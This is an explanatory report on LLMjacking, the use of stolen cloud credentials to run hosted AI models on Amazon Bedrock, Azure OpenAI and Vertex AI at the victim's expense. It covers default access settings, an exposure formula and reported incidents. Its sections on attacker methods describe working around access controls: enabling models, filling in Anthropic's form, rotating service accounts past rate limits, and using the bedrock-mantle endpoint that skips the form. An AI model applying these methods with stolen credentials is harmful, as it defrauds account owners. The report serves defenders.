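# Default model access, quotas and spending limits on Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI as security settings

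## How cloud AI platforms decide who can call a model

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out large AI models that answer questions and write text or code through Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Vertex AI. A customer's program sends text to an address on the provider's network. The provider runs the model on its own machines, returns an answer, and adds the charge to the same cloud bill as the customer's storage and servers. The provider must decide which models each new customer can call, in which parts of the world, how fast, and how much the customer can spend. Each of these settings has a default value, which applies if the customer does nothing.

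The defaults matter for security because anyone who copies a program's credential can make the same calls as the program. The credential may be an access key, an API key or a session token. LLMjacking is the use of stolen cloud credentials to run hosted AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig coined the word from "LLM", for large language model. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an early case in which thieves took credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They used the credentials to target ten hosted model services, intending to resell the access while the account owner paid. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

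### What the three platforms sell

Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that sells access to models from many companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Amazon itself. The catalogue grows quickly. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reports two additions from the first week of December alone: OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber and Amazon's Ergo.

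Azure OpenAI began as Microsoft's way of selling OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. It is now part of Microsoft Foundry, a larger product that also offers models from Anthropic and other companies, and its full name is "Azure OpenAI in Microsoft Foundry Models". In 2026 Google renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, after its own Gemini models, though "Vertex AI" is still the handier name.

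Google also offers the same models through the Gemini API, a separate product for developers who want to start quickly with a single key. It has its own limits and settings. Both Vertex AI and the Gemini API run inside Google Cloud projects, so a company that has never used either may still own projects in which someone could turn one on.

All three companies meter use in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. They bill customers for both the tokens they send and the tokens the model writes, at prices that vary by model. Customers usually pay as they go. Google Cloud, for instance, charges only for what the customer uses on its standard terms and requires no upfront commitment. This suits a developer trying out an idea, but because there is no prepaid balance to run out, a thief can keep adding to the bill until a limit stops the calls or somebody notices.

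### Accounts, subscriptions and projects

Each cloud platform groups a customer's resources and their charges in a container, and a company can govern many containers at once from the level above them.

| Platform | Container that gathers the charges | Level above it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS account | AWS organisation, run from a management account |
| Azure OpenAI | Azure subscription | Management groups, inside the company's Azure directory |
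| Vertex AI and the Gemini API | Google Cloud project, linked to a billing account | Google Cloud organisation, if the customer has one |

Companies of any size tend to have many of these containers, such as one for the website, one for each team and a few left over from old experiments. In *Updates to your AWS Sign-In experience*, Chowla (2026) announced a new way of joining AWS that a limited number of customers would see first. Under it, AWS places each account inside a "project", and a customer's projects together make up the organisation. This will make the vocabulary more confusing, because an AWS project is a wrapper around an account and is unrelated to a Google project.

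Usage limits sometimes apply at a different level from billing. Microsoft sets rate quotas (limits on use per minute) for each subscription, with separate quotas for each region, model and deployment type. Google Cloud sets a throughput level for the whole organisation, based on its projects' combined spending on eligible services over the past 30 days. A thief with a credential from a little-used Google Cloud project can therefore use throughput that is available because of another project's spending.

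### The checks that a request meets

When a program sends a request to a model, the platform can apply five checks before the model answers: permission, enablement, region, rate quota and spending cap. A platform may run some of these checks together, and not necessarily in this order.

The platform checks permission first. It identifies the credential and checks whether the rules attached to that identity allow it to call models at all, and the requested model in particular. A company can also set an organisation-level policy, which sits above individual accounts or projects and limits what anyone in them can do. On AWS, such a policy can block model calls in every account it covers, whatever permissions local developers have given themselves.

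Enablement is the step, if there is one, that someone must take before an account can call a given model, and here the platforms differ most. On Azure, a customer has to create a deployment, a named instance of the model to which programs address their requests. On Google Cloud, someone has to switch on the relevant service in the project. Bedrock used to require a request for access to each model, but since a change in October 2025 its models have been on by default. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, this holds in all commercial regions, and an ordinary call can enable another company's model, because the first call starts the account's subscription to it in the background. Setup can take up to 15 minutes, and calls may already succeed during that time. For models sold through AWS Marketplace, AWS's software shop, the account needs a valid payment method, and the caller needs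 permission to subscribe if nobody in the account has done so before. On one of Bedrock's two main endpoints, first-time users of Anthropic's models must also fill in a short form about the intended use.

A request must also go to a region, a geographic group of data centres in which a cloud service is offered. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists a separate network address for Bedrock in each region. A model may be available in only some regions, and a company may have blocked the regions it does not use. If a platform meters each region separately, a caller gets a separate allowance in each and can use the model more by calling it in several. With Google's recommended "global" endpoint, Google Cloud instead sends the request to whichever region has the most free capacity.

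The next control is the rate quota, measured in tokens per minute (TPM) or requests per minute (RPM). Microsoft explains its version in the most detail. For each request, Azure estimates the most tokens it might use, based on the length of the prompt and the longest reply the caller has allowed. It adds this estimate to a running count that resets every minute. Once the count reaches the limit, Azure refuses further requests with status code 429 ("too many requests") until the next minute begins. Azure calculates billed use separately, after the model has finished, so a program that allows long replies but receives short ones can hit its quota while its billed use looks low.

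A rate quota limits how fast a caller can spend, but not the total. Microsoft gives the example of a quota of 240,000 tokens per minute for GPT-4o in one US region. A caller who used the full quota around the clock could process about 346 million tokens every day. On Vertex AI, the throughput that Google Cloud publishes for each usage tier (a level that rises with the customer's spending) is a minimum for good performance, and traffic can exceed it whenever there is spare capacity. A fixed limit of 30,000 requests per minute still applies to each model in each region.

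The last check, and the only one based on money, is the spending cap. The platform stops serving requests when spending reaches the cap, whereas a budget alert only sends a message. Caps that act on model calls are recent. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists cost controls among the features in public preview in November 2026, and Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) describes them. The customer chooses a budget in dollars or tokens, a period after which the count resets, and a threshold at which to block requests. Foundry checks each incoming request against its own running total, because the official billing figures arrive hours later. The request that crosses the threshold can still finish, but the ones after it fail. Foundry does not block requests this way until a customer creates a control and sets a blocking threshold. Without that threshold, the control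 only records usage. For Bedrock, AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* notes that AWS has no built-in cap for individual users and offers a design that customers can build themselves. The new AWS sign-up does let customers on the paid plan set a monthly spend limit on a project.

Azure returns the code 429 when a rate quota is exhausted, when Microsoft's data centres are short of capacity, and when a budget is spent. Defenders can tell these cases apart by the accompanying message. In a subscription that normally has little traffic, repeated 429s may mean that a thief is hitting the quota limit, but defenders could easily dismiss them as congestion.

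### What each kind of credential permits

How many of these checks stop a thief depends on which credential the thief has stolen. The narrowest is a key that can only call models. Bedrock API keys come close, since they work for Bedrock but do not open the customer's databases or servers. A key to an Azure OpenAI resource can call only the deployments that already exist there, at the rates their owner assigned. If the owner deployed one small model with a modest quota, that is all the thief can use. A Bedrock key is not limited to models the owner chose to deploy, because most models are already enabled and the key can call any that its permissions do not exclude.

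A developer's identity can usually create resources as well as use them. On Azure, those resources include model deployments, so a thief who steals the identity can deploy the most expensive model for which the subscription has quota left. On Bedrock, a developer with Marketplace permissions can enable a new model for the account by calling it. Other developers can then call that model without those permissions, because AWS requires them only the first time anyone in the account uses it.

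A thief with an administrator's identity can change the settings, for example by granting permissions, lifting a policy that blocked a region, or raising or deleting a budget. Microsoft states that blocked requests succeed again once someone raises the budget or removes the control. Only the limits that the provider controls remain. An administrator on Azure can ask for a larger quota, for example, but Microsoft has to approve the request and gives priority to customers who are using their existing quota. Such limits protect better against a thief than limits the account can lift itself, but they also frustrate honest customers who need more capacity quickly.

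Thieves may use one stolen credential to find others. Muncaster reports that the credentials first stolen in Mandiant's 2026 cases included keys for AI services, general AWS credentials, Google service account keys (which belong to programs, not people), session tokens and access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. The intruders then looked for further credentials and wider permissions. Limiting a key's permissions is therefore good protection only if no broader credential is stored alongside it. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes a related change observed at Sysdig, where thieves at first used whatever models the victim had available but later tried to enable others.

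### Accounts whose owners never opened the AI service

A company that sells a product built on Bedrock has had reasons to look at these settings. It knows roughly what a normal day costs and has probably decided who may call which model. It may well stand to lose more per hour than a beginner, since quotas often rise with use. But the defaults no longer describe its account very well, because its staff have replaced many of them.

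A retailer might instead use AWS only to run its website. Nobody there has opened the Bedrock console, so every setting is still at its default, and nobody monitors Bedrock usage because there has never been any. The retailer's credentials were created for other purposes, but a key with broad permissions also gives access to Bedrock. Red Sky Alliance, relaying an investigation by the security company Fortinet, describes a compromise in which a leaked long-lived AWS key led to unauthorised use of models on Bedrock. It lists any organisation with AWS accounts as a potential victim, a far larger group than Bedrock's customers.

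An account that has never used a model is exposed differently on each platform. In the retailer's AWS account, the models are already on, so a caller with sufficient permissions can use them at once. Anthropic's form may not prevent this, because when a company submits it from the management account, AWS extends the approval to the organisation's other accounts. A subscription newly set up for Azure OpenAI has default quota for most available models but no deployment, so a thief needs an identity that can create one. In an unused Google Cloud project, someone must first enable the service.

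## What a stolen credential can cost its owner

Exposure is the most a stolen credential could cost its owner in a given time under the settings in force. Defenders can calculate it before a theft because it depends on settings and list prices, not on what the thief does. Most actual bills should be lower.

### The formula

For a single model in a single region, the calculation is short. The rate quota sets the tokens per minute (TPM), a day has 1,440 minutes, and the provider publishes a price per token. Multiplying the three gives the most that anyone can spend on that model in that region in a day. Most credentials reach several models, often in several regions, so the full figure is a sum:

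> Daily exposure = the sum, over every reachable model and region, of TPM × 1,440 × price per token

A model is reachable if someone holding the credential can call it, or can enable it and then call it. A quota shared by several models or regions counts only once toward the total, at the price of the most expensive model it covers.

A spending cap can cut the total short, though not instantly, since the platform has to count the spending before it can act on it:

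> With a spending cap, daily exposure = the smaller of that sum and (what is left of the cap + what the thief spends before the cap takes effect)

Suppose a thief can run up charges of $9,000 a day, or $6.25 a minute, and the owner has $500 left under a monthly cap. The thief reaches the cap after 80 minutes. If the platform takes another hour to block the calls, the loss is $875, and the thief can spend nothing more until the cap resets.

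Some quotas count requests instead of tokens. These do little to limit the bill unless something else limits the size of each request, because the caller largely controls how many tokens each request uses. Vertex AI's limit of 30,000 requests per minute, for example, allows 300 million TPM if each request uses 10,000 tokens. Even at one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $432,000 a day, provided Google Cloud had the capacity to serve it all.

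### One model in one region

A quota of 1 million tokens per minute (TPM) allows up to 1.44 billion tokens a day. At *p* dollars per million tokens, a stolen credential could cost its owner up to 1,440*p* dollars a day.

The price *p* is hard to choose because providers charge more for output (the tokens the model writes) than for input (the tokens the customer sends). If *s* is output's share of the total tokens, the average price is (1 − *s*) × the input price + *s* × the output price. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model in Microsoft's quota example, has a list price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

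| Output as a share of all tokens | Average price per million tokens | Daily exposure at 1 million TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.50 | $3,600 |
| 10% | $3.25 | $4,680 |
| 25% | $4.38 | $6,300 |
| 50% | $6.25 | $9,000 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $14,400 |

The same quota can cost four times as much at one end of the table as at the other. Real traffic falls between these extremes, because every call needs a prompt and nearly every call gets a reply. Short questions with long answers come close to the bottom row, while a coding assistant that resends much of a project with each request is nearer the top. Since the thief chooses the mix of input and output, a cautious defender should use the output price.

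The maximum daily bill rises in proportion to the quota and the model's price. For GPT-4o, Microsoft's example quota of 240,000 TPM allows $2,160 a day at an even split between input and output. GPT-4o is an old and fairly cheap model, and Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that newer and more complex models cost more per token. At four times GPT-4o's price, a quota of 1 million TPM would allow $36,000 a day at the same split. On Azure the bill should stay somewhat below the maximum, because Azure counts each request against the quota as if the reply were the greatest length allowed.

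### Sysdig's estimates of 2024

Sysdig's May 2024 figure of over $46,000 a day was calculated this way, not taken from a bill. Brucato based it on Anthropic's Claude 2 on Bedrock, which then had an initial quota of 500,000 tokens per minute for input and output combined. Input cost $0.008 per thousand tokens and output $0.024, so he used the average of $0.016. At that price, using the full quota costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day in one region. He multiplied this by four regions to get $46,080.

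The true maximum is higher than this estimate, which Brucato called the worst case, because the estimate weights input and output tokens equally. The same quotas would have allowed about $69,000 a day if nearly all the tokens had been output, and about $23,000 if nearly all had been input. Brucato also counted only Claude 2, though a credential that could call it might well have reached other models. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that a thief uses the full quota in all four regions every minute of the day and that nobody intervenes.

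Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the figure to over $100,000 a day for accounts with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most expensive model. Sysdig scaled up its May estimate on the assumption that a newer model might cost the victim two to three times as much, which gives a range of about $92,000 to $138,000. The difference in price is enough to explain the increase. Claude 3 Opus launched at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, an equally weighted average of $45, compared with $16 for Claude 2. With the May quotas and regions unchanged, the formula gives $129,600. But the quota for Opus may have differed from the one for Claude 2, so the September figure is rougher than the May one.

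Sysdig also monitored real traffic for several months and counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by thieves. Of these, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July 2024, or about 340 a minute. The burst shows how abruptly abuse can increase in an account that had been seeing a few hundred such requests a day, but the cost can't be calculated from the number of requests alone.

The owner can lose more than the model charges. As Brucato pointed out, a thief who uses up the quota locks the owner out of the same models, which could hurt a company whose product depends on them more than the bill does. If the credential has wide permissions, the thief can also buy more than tokens. Muncaster quotes Google on thieves who also rent graphics processors through the victim's account, and the formula doesn't include those charges.

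### The losses that Google and Mandiant reported

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which its Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published on 2 November, reports charges from real incidents. Mandiant had responded to multiple cases that year at financial services, retail, technology and transportation companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes daily charges of more than $100,000 and totals of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. One group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got in through a misconfigured service account key and soon ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

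In the most detailed case, a reseller called Jet Night sent over half a million calls in less than eight hours, and the victim's token bill came to almost $1 million (Duggan, 2026, *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*). Averaged over eight hours, that is roughly 1,000 calls and $2,000 a minute.

The first of those rates is more certain than the second. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports the calls and the bill separately, and does not place the whole sum within the eight hours. Google's headline figure of "exceeding $100,000" in a day would also understate a case that cost almost ten times as much in eight hours. The bill may well have built up over a longer period, in which case $2,000 a minute is too high.

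Two dollars is also a lot for one call. At GPT-4o's prices, it would buy 800,000 tokens of input or 200,000 of output. More expensive models and long coding sessions could bring the average closer to two dollars. But Unit 42 describes resellers whose tens of millions of calls a day produce hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, on the order of one cent per call. Sysdig's burst of 61,000 requests would have cost about $600 at one cent a call and $122,000 at two dollars, so defenders who monitor only the number of calls could misjudge the bill by a factor of 200.

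The formula can be used to estimate which settings would permit such losses. A bill of $100,000 a day is about $69 a minute. With tokens split evenly between input and output, that takes 11 million TPM at GPT-4o's prices but only about 1.5 million TPM at Claude 3 Opus's launch prices, so a few expensive models with moderate quotas would be enough. Spending $2,000 a minute would take 320 million TPM at GPT-4o's prices and 44 million at Claude 3 Opus's. If the Jet Night bill really did grow that fast, the victim must have had very large quotas, or the thieves must have used many models, regions or accounts at once. A request quota as large as Vertex AI's would not have slowed them, since 1,000 calls a minute is about a thirtieth of that quota.

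These figures should not be read as averages, because Duggan points out that Google chose to present large cases and gives no count of incidents or victims and no total loss. Companies are also more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss than after a small one. Other sources offer some support for the figures. Unit 42 worked on cases in which resellers used exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million before anyone contained the damage. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026), from a company that sells login software, mentions a bill of similar size and describes a software architect who found $25,000 of unauthorised use in April. Losses closer to $25,000 seldom make headlines and may be much more common, but nobody has published data that would show whether they are.

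A slower theft can cost as much if it goes unnoticed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, puts the amount at $600,000 and reports that the theft went unnoticed for weeks. Duggan says three weeks, which averages about $29,000 a day, well below Sysdig's 2024 ceilings. METR was not paying for the tokens, so it lost far less than the nominal bill. A company that does pay might have to bear the charges, since Unit 42 found that victims have very little recourse for recovering them.

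### Victims who had never used the service

Sugue reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never activated the AI services that the thieves used. According to Marc David's *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (2026), the thieves switched on Bedrock, the Gemini API or a similar service themselves with the keys they had stolen, and the charges mounted within hours, sometimes within minutes.

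A company that has never paid for AI models can't estimate its exposure from past bills, because the formula counts every model that the credential can enable. The retailer that uses AWS only for its website should therefore include Bedrock in its calculation if any of its keys has permission to call models there. A rarely used account may have smaller quotas than a busy one, which lowers the maximum loss. But often nobody is watching such an account for model charges, so the thief may have more days to spend.

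Sugue also describes a method that the report calls "burn and rotate". One attacker created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the provider's billing pages to see how much the victim was being charged. Duggan explains that thieves do this to get around rate limits. A quota on each identity therefore does little to stop an attacker who can create new ones, but a quota on the whole project or account still applies. Limits in a company's own routing software can fail as well. Google lists a flaw in LiteLLM, a program companies use to route calls to different models, that attackers used to turn restricted keys into administrator keys.

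### The victim's loss and the thief's gain

Thieves earn much less than their victims lose. Google found that some criminals break in and others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, advertised an unlimited plan at about $60 a month. According to Duggan, a legitimate equivalent usually costs $100 to $250. Okta reports discounts of 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices in the wider market.

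Jet Night would have had to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the nearly $1 million that its victim was charged. With 1,000 subscribers, it would have taken in $60,000 a month. The number of its customers is unknown, but it probably took in far less than the victim was charged, because the victim pays list price for every token while subscribers pay a flat fee. The reseller also has no reason to limit usage, since extra tokens cost it nothing as long as the stolen credentials keep working.

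A cap that reduces a victim's possible loss from $1 million to $1,000 removes nearly all the harm to that victim, but a reseller can make up some of the lost capacity by pooling more stolen credentials. To make the trade in stolen access unprofitable, limits would have to be low on most of the accounts that thieves can get into, including many whose owners have never changed a default. Google expects the trade to grow and, Muncaster reports, predicts that criminals will come to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

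### Which term each setting changes

Google recommends spending caps, per-model quotas, and API keys restricted by model and usage. Duggan also highlights Google's advice to deny access to cloud AI services by default and grant it only where needed. These measures affect different parts of the formula.

| Setting | Term it changes | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, allow lists and other organisation-level policies | Reachable models and regions | Remove whole terms from the sum |
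| Enablement | Reachable models | Removes a model only if the stolen credential cannot enable it |
| Region restrictions | Reachable regions | Remove blocked regions, each of which may carry its own quota |
| Rate quota and usage tier | TPM | Raise or lower the ceiling in proportion |
| Choice of permitted models | Price per token | Excludes the most expensive models |
| Spending cap | The upper limit on the total | Replaces the sum when the cap is lower |
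| Speed at which the platform counts spending | Spending before the cap takes effect | Adds to the loss for as long as the delay lasts |
| Budget alert | None of the daily terms | May reduce the number of days the theft lasts |

The settings in the first three rows can reduce exposure to zero, which suits an account with no use for AI. A company that uses models has to keep some of the terms in the sum, so it must rely more on quotas and caps. The quota is harder to set well than the cap because it has to be high enough for the busiest minute of an ordinary day, but the formula multiplies it by all 1,440 minutes. A program that needs 1 million TPM for ten minutes a day uses at most 10 million tokens a day, but the quota it needs allows 1.44 billion. A daily spending cap can be set much closer to what the company spends.

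Google also advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident, and lists the log events that show such an activation on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. In an account with no legitimate AI use, these events could warn the owner before there are any charges to trigger a budget alert.

The calculation has to use the settings as the thief could change them. Unit 42 found that thieves with privileged developer accounts can remove billing limits and switch off alerts and logging. For a credential with those powers, the calculation should leave out any cap or policy that its holder can remove. It should include every model the provider would let the account enable, at the highest quota the provider would grant without a review.

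## Switching on models in Amazon Bedrock

Before August 2025, a new AWS account could not call a model on Bedrock until someone in the account had requested access to it. A thief with a stolen credential could therefore use only the models that the owner had turned on, or that the thief had the permissions to turn on. AWS has since dropped this requirement for almost every model, so a stolen credential now exposes more models. How much protection customers lost depends on how often the requirement had stopped thieves.

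### The Model access page

The Bedrock console, the website where customers manage the service, used to have a "Model access" page that listed the models on offer and showed which ones the account could use. A user with sufficient permissions requested a model there, and once AWS granted access, everyone in the account could use it. *Bedrock Configuration*, a manual from the software vendor Nomad Media, still describes this system.

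Approval for some models was automatic. In a log that Sysdig published in 2024, a request to enable AI21's Jamba-Instruct returned "SUCCESS". For Anthropic's models, customers first had to submit a form describing their intended use. AWS told customers in 2024 to submit the form from the Model access page, wait for its button to turn grey, then select Anthropic's models and save the change. In the comments on these instructions, one customer reported waiting two weeks for approval. Someone later replied that access did not begin until the customer saved the change, so a review may not have caused the delay.

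### The change between August and October 2025

AWS began with two OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It added them to Bedrock on 5 August 2025 and made them available to all Bedrock users without activation on 19 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025) also said that AWS would soon do the same for its other current serverless models, and that new ones would launch with access already on. Serverless models run on machines that AWS manages, so customers don't have to set up a server.

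On 7 October, AWS changed AmazonBedrockFullAccess, a set of permissions that customers can attach to users and programs. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, the new version enables access to all serverless models by default. Because AWS maintains this set, the change also applied to existing users and programs with it attached.

The general change followed on 15 October, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced immediate access to all serverless models in every commercial region. AWS retired the Model access page in those regions, along with the PutFoundationModelEntitlement permission, which had controlled access requests.

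Some customers lost a safeguard when AWS retired the permission to enable models. If a security team had left expensive models off and forbidden developers to enable them, that rule no longer has any effect, according to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*. Rules that forbid calls to the models still work, and AWS advised customers who had relied on the model access page to use those rules instead.

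### What happens on the first call

Many third-party models still require a subscription through AWS Marketplace, which Bedrock starts automatically. If the account has no valid payment method, or the caller lacks permission to subscribe, unsubscribe and view subscriptions, the subscription fails and Bedrock refuses later calls. AWS's *How do I resolve "Access denied" errors* suggests either giving the caller Marketplace permissions, which can be limited to particular models, or having an administrator activate the model once for the whole account.

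Calls may still succeed during the setup period of up to 15 minutes, and AWS states that denying permission to subscribe will not by itself block the first call. Someone with a credential that lacks Marketplace permissions might therefore be able to use a model until AWS starts refusing calls. The potential loss is modest. At 1 million tokens per minute, split evenly between input and output, 15 minutes on one model would cost about $94 at GPT-4o's prices and $675 at Claude 3 Opus's launch prices.

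The first call to a model also counts as agreement to its licence. AWS advises companies that need to review the terms to block the model until they have done so. A thief who makes the first call could accept a licence that nobody at the company has read, though whether the agreement would bind the company is a legal question.

Models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Meta, Qwen and OpenAI don't need a subscription, because AWS doesn't sell them through Marketplace. A caller with permission to use these models generally needs nothing else. Not all of them are small or cheap. For example, they include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AWS was using in its introductory code samples for Bedrock by August 2026.

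A defender who watches only for new Marketplace subscriptions would miss calls to these models, and attackers can try stolen keys on Bedrock very quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offered fake AWS credentials to anyone who looked for them. One attacker stole 53 credentials in six days and tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of stealing it.

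### Why deleting access does not keep a model off

On the old Model access page, a customer could clear the box beside a model, and the model stayed off until someone selected it again. A customer can still end the subscription to a third-party model by deleting its agreement, but AWS notes that calling the model will create the agreement again. To keep the model off, the customer has to deny calls to it.

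If a company cancels the subscriptions that a thief created but overlooks another stolen credential with Marketplace permissions, the next call from that credential can restore those subscriptions. Models sold outside Marketplace have no subscription to cancel.

A rule against subscribing has no effect on models the account has already subscribed to, because later callers don't need Marketplace permissions. If the rule names particular models, it also doesn't cover any that AWS adds later.

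### Anthropic's first-use form

AWS kept Anthropic's form when it removed the page. The customer enters a company name, a website, an industry and a description of the intended use, and states whether the users will be inside the company, outside it or both. The description can be up to 8,192 characters long. People without a company website can give a portfolio, a GitHub profile or a project's web address instead.

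Customers get access as soon as they successfully submit the form, which leaves no time for anyone to check the answers first. Anthropic says the same in the setup instructions for its coding tool, Claude Code.

Submitting the form once covers an account in all commercial regions except opt-in regions, which a customer must switch on before using. The customer has to submit the form again in those regions. A submission from the management account covers the whole organisation, so in a company with 200 accounts, one legitimate request can remove this obstacle from the other 199, including any that nobody uses.

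The form requirement can still stop a thief from using Claude in an account where nobody has submitted the form. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines a script that checks whether stolen AWS credentials work on Bedrock. According to a comment in the script, a missing form blocks every Claude model in the account but no other company's models. When a request is refused for this reason, the script stops trying Claude in that region and continues with other models. Someone who abuses stolen credentials wrote the comment, but it matches AWS's published rules.

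A thief can fill in the form if the stolen credential has permission to submit it. *When AI Gets Hijacked*, a 2024 investigation by the security company Permiso, found that attackers did this when an account had no form on file and reused the existing form when it had one. One attacker often gave the same Brazilian web address for the company's website. Account owners can check for such entries with a function, described in AWS's *GetUseCaseForModelAccess*, that returns the submitted answers. They have good reason to investigate if nobody in the company remembers completing the form.

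AWS also turns some customers away at the form. In *Anthropic FTU form blocked* ("FTU" means "first-time use"), a 2026 post on AWS's question-and-answer site, a customer with the right permissions and a valid bank card described being refused. The customer later explained that the account was new and that AWS needed to see more activity. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* tells customers to contact the sales department if they still cannot call a model after completing every activation step. Such screening may stop criminals who open new accounts, but it would probably protect the retailer less, because its account has years of ordinary activity.

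#### The bedrock-mantle exemption

The newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, does not require the form. AWS introduced it in December 2025 for programs written for OpenAI's interface. The exemption appears in AWS's July 2026 documentation. In August, AWS began recommending the older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, for new applications, but said it would continue to fully support bedrock-mantle. AWS's list of documentation changes up to 24 August does not include a withdrawal of the exemption, so defenders should assume it still applies.

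Not every credential can do this. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists separate permissions for calls to the newer endpoint, so a key with permissions only for bedrock-runtime can't call it. An administrator's identity normally has both sets of permissions. A company that relies on the form to keep Claude off should therefore check who can use bedrock-mantle, and a rule that denies calls needs to cover both endpoints.

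### Data settings for newer Claude models

In June 2026, AWS made an exception to access by default. Before customers can call Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, they must choose a data-retention mode that lets AWS keep their data and share it with the model's provider. Until they do, Bedrock lists the models as unavailable and blocks requests to them. When Fable 5 launched, customers could change the setting only programmatically, not in the console. The setting applies separately in each region. AWS did not change the retention rules for Claude models released before Fable 5.

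Bedrock's two endpoints store this retention setting separately. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* (2026) reports that the model was still unavailable on bedrock-mantle when an engineer tried it in July, even though the engineer had changed the account's other retention setting in June. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, from September, describes a milder requirement for the next version, under which AWS keeps the data for its own safety review and the customer does not have to share it with Anthropic.

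These settings exist to obtain consent for keeping data, but they also keep some of Anthropic's most capable models off in accounts where nobody has changed them. They offer little protection against a credential with broad Bedrock permissions. In the July test, the token that called the model had also changed the setting. Once the owner opts in the whole account for one project, the setting no longer stops the account's other credentials from being used to call these models in that region.

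### Manual activation in GovCloud

AWS GovCloud (US), a separate set of regions for American government agencies and their contractors, still has the Model access page. AWS describes a manual process there, in which someone with the necessary permissions selects the models, reads the licence terms and submits the request. Requests for Anthropic's models still include a description of the use case, and whether access is granted depends on the customer's answers.

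In AWS GovCloud, customers must enable third-party models in both their GovCloud account and the linked commercial account that handles its billing. Calling the model from the commercial account in either of two US regions enables it there. Amazon's own models need activation only in GovCloud.

Someone who steals a GovCloud key that can only call models is therefore still limited to the models the owner selected. A thief with an administrator's identity in GovCloud can select more, but selecting a third-party model that the commercial account has never enabled also requires access to that account.

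### Whether the old step stopped thieves

By September 2024, the attackers Sysdig observed no longer limited themselves to models that victims had already enabled. Sysdig concluded that the activation requirement "should not be considered a security measure", because attackers could complete it themselves.

Sysdig's published logs only partly support such a firm conclusion. The request for AI21's model succeeded, which shows that a thief with the right permissions could get past the ordinary step. But the attempts Sysdig observed to submit Anthropic's form produced errors, and in the example it published, the form's data was missing. Thieves at that time wanted Anthropic's models most, so the form was the more valuable part of the barrier.

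Other attackers did gain access to Anthropic's models. In June 2024, Permiso placed an AWS key for a decoy account in a public file on GitHub. Intruders tried to use it on Bedrock within minutes. Over the next six weeks, attackers from 12 networks tried nine kinds of request, including requests to submit the form and enable models. In early August, one intruder's traffic rose sharply, and Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful model calls in two days. AWS had noticed the exposed key on the first day and notified Permiso. On 1 August it applied a standard quarantine policy, but the policy did not then cover Bedrock. AWS blocked the activity about 42 days after the first malicious use.

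The activation step did block some calls. In a July 2024 log entry from Permiso, AWS rejected an intruder's call because the account had no access to the requested Claude model. Permiso describes intruders requesting access to a model when they found it unavailable, so a refusal delayed an attack but did not necessarily end it.

In a case from November 2024, a different control, organisation-level policies, stopped an attacker from using models at one company. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* follows the attacker through several companies' AWS accounts. At this company, the attacker had an administrator's key, but the first attempts to call models failed. The attacker then created a new user, made the request that submits Anthropic's form, and tried to accept the agreements for particular models. The policies blocked both the agreements and the model calls. The attacker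 created two more users and repeated the process, but failed again.

These reports probably understate how often the old activation step worked, because an attacker who tries a few models, finds them off and leaves gives researchers little to write about. The script that McCloskey examined suggests that automated tools stop trying a model when its activation is incomplete. But the reports include no case in which the activation step alone kept out a thief with wide permissions.

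#### Intrusions since the change

Thieves with administrator permissions have continued to use much the same methods since October 2025. On 28 November 2025, an attacker entered an AWS environment with credentials from publicly accessible storage. Sysdig reports that the stolen identity had only restricted permissions on Bedrock. But the attacker gained full administrator privileges in less than ten minutes and called Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Sysdig believes that the victim had created the stolen identity to automate tasks on Bedrock. The victim was therefore probably already using Bedrock, and the old activation step might have made little difference.

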